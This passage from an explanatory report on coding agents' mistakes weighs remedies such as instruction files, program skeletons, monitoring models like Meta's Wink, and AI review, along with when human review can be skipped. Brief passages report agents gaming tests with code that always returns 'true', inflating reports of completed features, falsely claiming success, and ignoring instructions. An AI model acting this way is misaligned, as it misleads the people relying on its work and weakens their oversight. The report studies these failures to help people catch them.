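The easiest remedy is a file of standing instructions such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Karpathy found that a few simple instructions did not stop the habits he complained about, but other programmers still turned his complaints into a 65-line instruction file. The file is a community project, not a release by Karpathy or Anthropic (Agentpedia, 2026). Its four principles are to think before coding, keep the code simple, change only what the task requires, and work towards a goal that the agent can check. By May 2026, about 112,000 GitHub users had starred the project (flowhat-blog.pages.dev, 2026).

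Zhenylenko (2026, *Karpathy skills on OpenClaw*) added rules like these to one project's existing instructions and had three agents attempt 40 of its past pull requests. An AI judge scored the results from −1 to 1.

| Agent | Overall quality | Unrequested documentation (higher means less of it) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auggie | No change | +0.06 | −3% |
| Claude Code | −0.07 | +0.05 | −10% |
| Codex | No change | +0.06 | −8% |

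The rules reduced unrequested work, as intended. But Claude Code also changed about 5% fewer files and its correctness score fell, so it may have left out some necessary changes. Zhenylenko works for Augment, which sells Auggie. The scores don't measure whether the agents stated their assumptions, which is the point of the first principle.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction files on 438 tasks with four agents. AI-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on well-known projects and 2% on lesser-known ones, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. Chance could explain all three differences. AI-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

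The agents did follow the files. They used the Python tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But the project overviews that many of the files contained did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent can't learn elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions. Following a convention may please a maintainer without affecting the tests, so the success rate probably understates the value of such files.

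A smaller experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no measurable gain in correctness over 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, though it could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. It attributes the failures to poor implementation rather than missing knowledge of the project.

To follow the instruction "state your assumptions", an agent has to notice that it is making an assumption. It doesn't have to notice this to follow "use uv" or a rule to run a particular check, such as printing the current folder's name before creating files.

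### Plans and program skeletons

Planning first should help with wrong assumptions, because a user can correct a sentence in a plan more easily than a finished feature. Karpathy found plan mode useful, but there is little direct evidence that it reduces errors. The closest experiment is in *Skeleton Coding* (2026), by Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services. It compared prose design documents with "skeletons", which are outlines of a program in code-like form.

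A skeleton lists the program's data types and functions, with each function's inputs and outputs, and the agent fills in the code. It can also include contracts, short statements of what each function must guarantee. In the shop that rejects accented names, a contract might state that the function "check_name" returns yes or no and never changes the name. The agent's code could still strip the accents from a copy of the name during the check, but José's parcels would keep the accent in his name.

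Golatkar and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for skeletons. Suppose a program has n stages, and each stage combines one new yes-or-no input with a yes-or-no result from the stage before. Each stage has four possible input combinations, so 4n tests can check every stage separately. Someone who sees only the final output may need 2ⁿ tests, because a later stage can hide an earlier mistake. With ten stages, that is 40 tests compared with 1,024. The larger number is a worst case, but it shows why tests of a whole program can miss faults that are easy to find in its parts.

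In the experiments, four models rebuilt existing programs from different kinds of description. The table shows the average share of tests passed on two of the three benchmarks.

| What the agent received | SlopCodeBench | SDDBench |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 71.7% | 29.0% |
| A prose design document | 61% to 71% | 40% to 53% |
| The best skeletons | 89.2% | 74.2% |

Prose designs helped on SDDBench but apparently not on SlopCodeBench. Adding examples or tests of the program's behaviour raised the pass rate by at most 9.4 percentage points. Skeletons also reduced structural erosion, from 0.66 to 0.56 on SlopCodeBench and from 0.41 to 0.24 on SDDBench. Descriptions of behaviour sometimes increased it.

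These gains are probably larger than a user would get, because the researchers derived each skeleton from a finished, working program. A user has to work out a good structure without one. Someone who hadn't realised that MenuGen's customers might have two email addresses could easily write a skeleton that matches payments by email. Overly detailed contracts lowered the pass rate, especially for smaller models.

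In a more realistic experiment, agents maintained their own skeletons while repairing a program over eight rounds. Their final error rates were similar to those of agents without skeletons, but they consulted the original program 32% less often and their code was less eroded.

### Complexity measurements during the work

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* describes a tool that measures an agent's code after every turn that changes it. The tool lists each changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and prompts the agent to simplify it before continuing. It can also provide coverage feedback, a list of changed lines that the agent's own tests never run.

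Because a frequent reminder might improve the code even without measurements, the researchers compared five conditions: no feedback, a reminder only, complexity reports, coverage reports, and both reports. They tested four models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on three benchmarks in each condition.

Complexity reports reduced erosion by much more than the reminder did. On SlopCodeBench, erosion fell almost to zero for all four models, including GPT-6 Luna, which had averaged 0.70 with the reminder alone. The reports made little difference for Claude Haiku 5.5 there, because the reminder had already brought its erosion down to 0.05. On Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries, erosion fell by 49% to 86%. The effect was small on the third benchmark, where agents update existing projects.

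Much of the improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones. When the researchers merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the difference on SlopCodeBench remained for the three models other than Haiku. But the total number of branches also fell by 14% to 21%, so the agents had simplified some of the logic.

The feedback had no clear effect on whether the programs worked. With both reports, the share of hidden tests passed rose by an average of 3.1 percentage points on Commit0 and fell by an average of 1.7 on SlopCodeBench, and chance could explain either result. The researchers point out that many failures come from misread requirements or faulty logic in code that is already simple, which a complexity report can't reveal.

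### A second model that watches the agent

A second model can look for problems that are harder to measure than complexity. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Meta in *Wink*. They first used AI classifiers to look for four problems in about 43,000 runs by Meta's developers, and found at least one in 29% of the runs.

| Problem | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 16.0% |
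| Repeatedly failing to use a tool | 14.0% |
| Making unrequested changes | 6.6% |
| Getting stuck in a loop | 5.2% |

Wink has a model read the record every few steps while the agent keeps working. If the model finds one of these problems, Wink inserts a correction that the agent can see but the user can't. In one case, the user had asked for a particular code-review tool, but the agent started reading the changes itself instead. After the correction, it used the tool and finished the task.

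Agents recovered in 91% of the runs with one correction and 79% of those with several. Another AI model judged recovery by checking whether the problem recurred in the next 15 steps and whether the agent made progress. These figures had no comparison group, and the researchers noticed that some agents had recovered before the correction arrived.

In a 15-day live experiment, Meta turned Wink on for a random half of the traffic. With Wink on, engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session, and the agents processed 5.3% less text. These effects are real but much smaller than the recovery rates suggest, partly because most runs had no detected problem to correct. Wink also doesn't check for mistaken assumptions about the code, so an agent that builds on one but shows no other problem would not trigger a correction.

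### Tests written by the agent

An agent that misunderstands the task will usually base its tests on the same misunderstanding. In the shop, it might write a test that enters "José" and expects "Jose", which passes because the code makes the same mistake. If someone later corrects the code, the test will fail, and an agent that relies on the test may put the mistake back.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models on short programming problems. They collected faulty programs that passed at least half of the official tests, then had the models write new tests. Tests written from the task description before any code existed exposed 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code exposed about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help.

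The faulty code therefore makes the tests worse, but the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults without it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise found that basing the expected results on the written requirements helped, but that people still had to check the tests.

Writing more tests doesn't seem to help agents solve more tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, which chance could explain.

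The agents' test files contained more commands to print values than checks of whether the values were right. Agents apparently used these files mainly to see what the code did, which they can also do without saving a test. By contrast, *REAgent* (2026) reports that even imperfect generated tests can substantially improve results. Its system first works out structured requirements and then bases its tests on them.

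### Review by another model

AI review should be most useful for catching wrong patches that pass the tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude models 90 patches to review for Django, a tool for building websites. All had passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and further checks showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the project and run code.

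| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

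Suppose 100 patches pass a project's tests and 17 of them are wrong, about the rate that Shen and colleagues calculated for Django. Opus 5.5 at high effort would reject about nine of the wrong patches and accept the other eight. It would also reject about five correct ones. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%, which is useful for 12 cents a patch but not enough to replace other checks.

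These figures may underestimate the reviewers. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter tests check something that the task description may not require, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Excluding those 32 patches leaves a sample too small to confirm that more effort helps.

Reviewers found fewer known bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 174 older pull requests that had each introduced a bug into a real project. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although AI judges considered 78% of its comments useful.

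These models are older than the Claude reviewers, and they had to look for any fault in a pull request instead of checking a patch against a reported problem. Having them criticise and revise their own reviews raised the detection rate for all four models. The two GPT models also did better on serious bugs, finding 46% to 49% of them.

A second review by the same model may add little. When Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 review 20 patches again at high effort, none of its verdicts changed. A different model might notice different faults, but GPT and Gemini models remained overconfident when Kaddour and colleagues had them judge each other's patches.

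### Matching remedies to errors

The table compares the measured remedies with common advice that these experiments did not test directly. One measured remedy, asking questions before starting work, greatly increased success on tasks from which researchers had removed details.

| Error | Remedies with measured support | Advice without a direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Tangled code | Skeletons, complexity reports, instructions that list faults to avoid | Asking afterwards whether a simpler version would do |
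| Unrequested work | Short rules against extras | Asking for a list of planned changes |
| Ignored instructions and loops | A second model that watches the run, with a small benefit | Repeating important rules during long sessions |
| Guesses about an unclear request | Questions before the work starts | Asking the agent to report its assumptions |
| Conceptual errors | Skeletons with the right structure, tests written before the code, AI review | Plan mode, rules such as "don't assume" |
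| False reports of success | Checking the report against the log, which detects some cases | Asking for evidence that each part works |

The measured remedies for conceptual errors are either unreliable or need a person who already understands part of the solution. For example, a skeleton can keep the accents in José's name if the person writing it knows that the name must stay intact. For a one-line fix, working out such requirements may take longer than reading the agent's change, so these remedies make most sense for larger jobs or code that agents will keep extending.

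## How much of the output can be used without review?

Nobody has measured how much of the output can safely be used without review. The answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether it could be undone, and whether it can be detected without relying on the model's own understanding. Programmers' advice ranges from watching every edit to banning human review. When maintainers of three open-source projects judged AI patches that had passed their tests, they accepted about 37%, though the patches came from models that are now old.

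### From watching every edit to reading nothing

In January 2026, Karpathy advised watching agents closely when they work on code that people care about. According to *Claude Code #4*, which quotes his note, he would do this in a large code editor open beside the agent. He also thought the enthusiasm for swarms of agents was premature. Several models have been released since then.

Edward Yang gives different advice in *Read Less, Steer More*. Junior programmers he was coaching had asked how to get better at reading code, because agents gave them so much of it. Yang answered that it was already a mistake to treat the output as code to read. Programmers who want to understand every line should decide the design themselves, treat the agent as "a really fast typist", and make it justify anything odd. The code is then easier to read because it follows their own plan. He suggests that beginners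 spend some time approving each edit by hand.

Yang suggests that programmers shift their effort from checking code to directing the model, but he does not recommend using code that nobody understands. The shift helps only if the programmer's own idea is right.

Other teams set high-level goals and rely on automatic checks. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product with Codex and wrote none of the code by hand. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months, and the product reached about a million lines of code. People may review a change but don't have to. Agents review each other's work, operate the program in a browser, and record videos of a bug before and after the fix. Automatic rules also limit which parts of the program can depend on which others.

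The agents copied poor patterns already in the code, so the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. Background agents now do much of that work. Lopopolo does not know whether the program's design will stay coherent over several years.

The AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, has a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Early on, the team's agent took shortcuts, such as passing a narrow test with code that always returned "true". The team now writes "scenarios" that describe what a user should be able to do, and often stores them outside the project so that agents can't rewrite them. A language model then helps judge how many runs of these scenarios would satisfy a user. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that this approach upends how people assign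 responsibility for software, and that regulators are not prepared for it.

Neither team reports how many defects reached its users, and OpenAI sells the agent its team used. Counts of finished work can also mislead. Sam Schillace, writing on a Microsoft site, describes a largely automated project to build a word processor. After 534 sessions, the system reported 1,111 completed features, but he found that many of them were single obscure properties of the Word file format.

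Willison now works more like the hands-off teams. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reads every line of code, even for software that other people use. He compares this to relying on another team's image-resizing service, whose code he would read only if something went wrong. But an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each success makes him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

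### Would maintainers accept code that passes its tests?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines how far people can rely on passing tests alone. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

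The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of them, so reviewers' standards vary a good deal even for code that was previously accepted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After that adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than they had on the tests. METR's unadjusted figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, a little over half the rate for human patches.

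Some reasons for rejecting a patch matter more than others when deciding whether to skip review. The maintainers could reject a patch because it did not fix the problem, broke other code, was verbose, or ignored the project's conventions. Poor style matters little in a script that someone will run once. The newer Claude models' remaining faults were more often in code quality, but maintainers still found patches that passed the tests without solving the problem.

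The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would usually get comments and revise the work. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. Newer models would probably do better, but their scores on FrontierCode, which also measures whether a maintainer would merge a change, are still far from perfect.

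### How much of the code do users keep?

Real users also reject a lot of what agents write. In the April 2026 version of their collection, Baumann and colleagues found that 44.3% of agent-written code survived into what users saved. By September the figure was 59.4%. Better agents may explain some of the rise, but the collection had also changed. The number of projects had more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions had fallen from 85% to 69%.

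Users deleted about 30% of the agents' code before saving. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions, and in 92 cases the code did not reappear in any form. Some of the deleted code may have been correct, since people also throw away experiments and change their minds.

The survival of code is equally uncertain evidence that the code is good. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly all of the saved code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they wrote part of it themselves. The agent may have done better work in the sessions where it wrote nearly everything, or users may have checked its code less carefully.

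A security scan gives some reason to suspect the latter. The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on each saved change. Changes written almost entirely by an agent introduced about one finding per 2,100 lines, compared with one per 6,700 when the user and the agent both contributed and one per 8,300 when the user wrote everything. The scan does not confirm that an attacker could exploit a finding, and people may give agents different kinds of work than they do themselves.

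### The company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Three of the researchers had also worked on the study of Cursor. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

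The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with colleagues' output in the same months. They attributed a gain of roughly 1.5 times to AI use. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone at once, so they could not tell how much of it came from AI.

People could not keep up with the reviewing, and the company handed most of the extra work to automatic reviewers.

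| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed automatically | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

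This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reversals capture only some kinds of error. A team reverses a change when it notices a problem early and removing the change is the easiest fix. In the shop that strips accents from names, José might complain a month later. By then other code would depend on the change, so a developer would probably correct the names with a new pull request. Duplicated code and overgrown functions rarely lead to a reversal either.

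Although the reversal rate did not change, reversals per developer grew 1.4-fold, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones. They acknowledge that their data miss outages, undetected defects and maintenance problems. The result doesn't show that human review is unnecessary, because people still reviewed two-thirds of the changes and may have chosen the riskier ones.

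### What companies say about their own reviews

Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code projects from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes.

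*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on LeadDev's survey of 377 engineers and leaders in the US and Europe. LeadDev is a publication for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it | 82% |
| The organisation relies on agents to review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
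| Very confident of understanding AI-written changes as well as human-written ones | 26% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects | 18% |
| The organisation tracks defects that reach users | 22% |

The "manual review" behind the 82% can be superficial. In the same survey, 58% said they understood a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. At the company that doubled its output, human reviewers approved half of all pull requests without comment. If only 22% of respondents' organisations track escaped defects, most of the others can't know whether their reviews work.

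*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a July and August 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. Of these, 81% said that AI coding tools had contributed to an outage or similar incident in the previous six months. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-written code reached users before engineers fully understood it. Undo, which sells debugging tools, sponsored the survey. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The survey relies on the leaders' own judgement of what caused each incident and does not compare AI-written code with human-written code.

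### Ten unreviewed changes

The chance of a hidden defect grows with each unreviewed change. Suppose an agent makes ten changes that nobody reviews, and each has a 10% chance of containing a defect. If the defects are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The same arithmetic makes the 81% figure less alarming. If one change in 1,000 causes an outage, a company that makes 1,660 changes has an 81% chance of at least one outage. The company that doubled its output averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month. At that scale, most companies would have an incident even if agents were very reliable.

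But an agent's errors are often linked. All ten changes might rest on the same assumption, such as that every customer has only one email address. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 90% chance that all ten changes are sound and a 10% chance that all ten are faulty.

One error can also lead to others. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents were about twice as likely to fail a request when they started from broken code. For example, if the chance of a defect is 10% while the code is sound, it would rise to about 20% after the first defect.

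| How the errors are linked | Chance of at least one defect | Average number of defects | Average number when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| One shared assumption | 10% | 1.0 | 10 |
| A first defect doubles later risks | 65% | 1.35 | 2.1 |

Spot checks are more likely to catch errors that share a cause. A person who reads one of ten changes at random has only a one in ten chance of seeing a defect that appears in a single change, but if all ten rest on the same wrong assumption, a reader who knows the relevant fact will see the error in any of them. Checking the assumption early is better still, because one question could prevent ten repairs.

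A reviewer's errors can also be correlated with the writer's. In Shen and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If it accepted the same share here, and the agent repaired everything it rejected, the chance of a defect remaining in each change would fall from 10% to 4.5%. The chance of at least one defect in ten changes would fall from 65% to 37%. A second, independent review of the same quality would reduce that chance to below 20%, but a reviewer that repeated the first one's verdicts would leave it at 37%.

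### Three questions to ask before skipping review

Review takes time, so it isn't worthwhile for every change. Suppose 5% of changes still have a defect after the automatic checks, and a person who spends half an hour reviewing each change catches 60% of those defects. Review then catches a defect in 3% of changes, so it saves time only if the average defect would otherwise cause more than about 17 hours of work (0.5 ÷ 0.03).

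A team will rarely know these numbers, but it can usually answer three questions about what they depend on:

1. What would a mistake cost, and who would pay for it?
2. Would someone notice the mistake in time to undo it?
3. Is there a check that doesn't depend on the model's own understanding of the task?

People can use the code without reading it if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. If a mistake would do serious harm or be permanent, someone should read the code that could cause it, unless an independent check covers that behaviour.

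A company can make mistakes easier to notice and undo. Willison (2026) describes Spawn, a service for building games, whose agents change the live program directly and release new versions every hour. About 60% of the agents' work starts from an error, a bug report, something odd in the logs or a feature request. Users sometimes find the faults first, which may be acceptable in a game but would not be in a hospital.

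A check is independent if the answers it compares the code against come from somewhere other than the model that wrote the code. Tests that the agent wrote for its own code are not independent, and keeping StrongDM's scenarios out of the agents' reach helps only if the scenarios are right. Willison argued in August that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change, which is true when a better check exists.

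*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Nobody could carefully read a change of more than a million lines, but Bun already had tests with about a million individual checks, and they worked for both versions. A new product has no such tests. Sumner also had AI reviewers look for faults, and he read much of the agents' output himself. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and according to Sumner hardly anyone noticed. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the project's success.

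### A script, a payment system and a proof

The rule gives different answers for three kinds of work.

| | Throwaway script | Payment system | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | A few minutes | Other people's money | Depends on who relies on the result |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, if the script works on copies | Only partly | Usually, until others build on it |
| Independent check | The user looks at the result | Payment records cover some errors | The proof checker covers every step |
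| What a person should read | Nothing | The code that moves money or grants access | What the proof claims to prove |

If someone asks an agent for a script that renames 500 holiday photos by date, a careless script could overwrite one photo with another that has the same date. Running the script on a copy of the folder makes that harmless and takes less effort than reading the code. A script that calculates a figure for a company's accounts is different, even if someone runs it only once, because a wrong figure can stay in the accounts long after the script is discarded.

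A company with a payment system like MenuGen's could compare Stripe's records each day with the credits it has issued. That would reveal that a customer had paid and received nothing. But if her credits had gone to another customer, the totals would still match, so someone has to read the code that decides which account gets the credits. They could skip the code for the checkout page's layout, provided it can't change the amount charged.

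CodeRabbit's chief executive recommends a division similar to Kerner's. He would send changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer responsible for that area. Most of his company's low-risk changes go out with no human review. CodeRabbit sells an alternative to human review, so his advice on risky changes goes against the company's commercial interest.

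A machine-checked proof needs the least reading for its length. In a language such as Lean, a small, trusted program checks that every step follows from earlier ones, and the check fails if there is a gap, however convincing the model's explanation sounds. A person can accept even a very long proof without reading it, after confirming that it relies on no unproved assumptions.

A proof checker doesn't check whether the proved statement is the one the user wanted. Suppose an agent proves that a sorting program always returns its items in order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement, so the statement must also require the output to contain exactly the items that went in. Claude Opus 4.8 often left out this kind of requirement when Ma and colleagues had it write its own specifications. A person should read the statement and the definitions it uses, even if they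 skip the rest.
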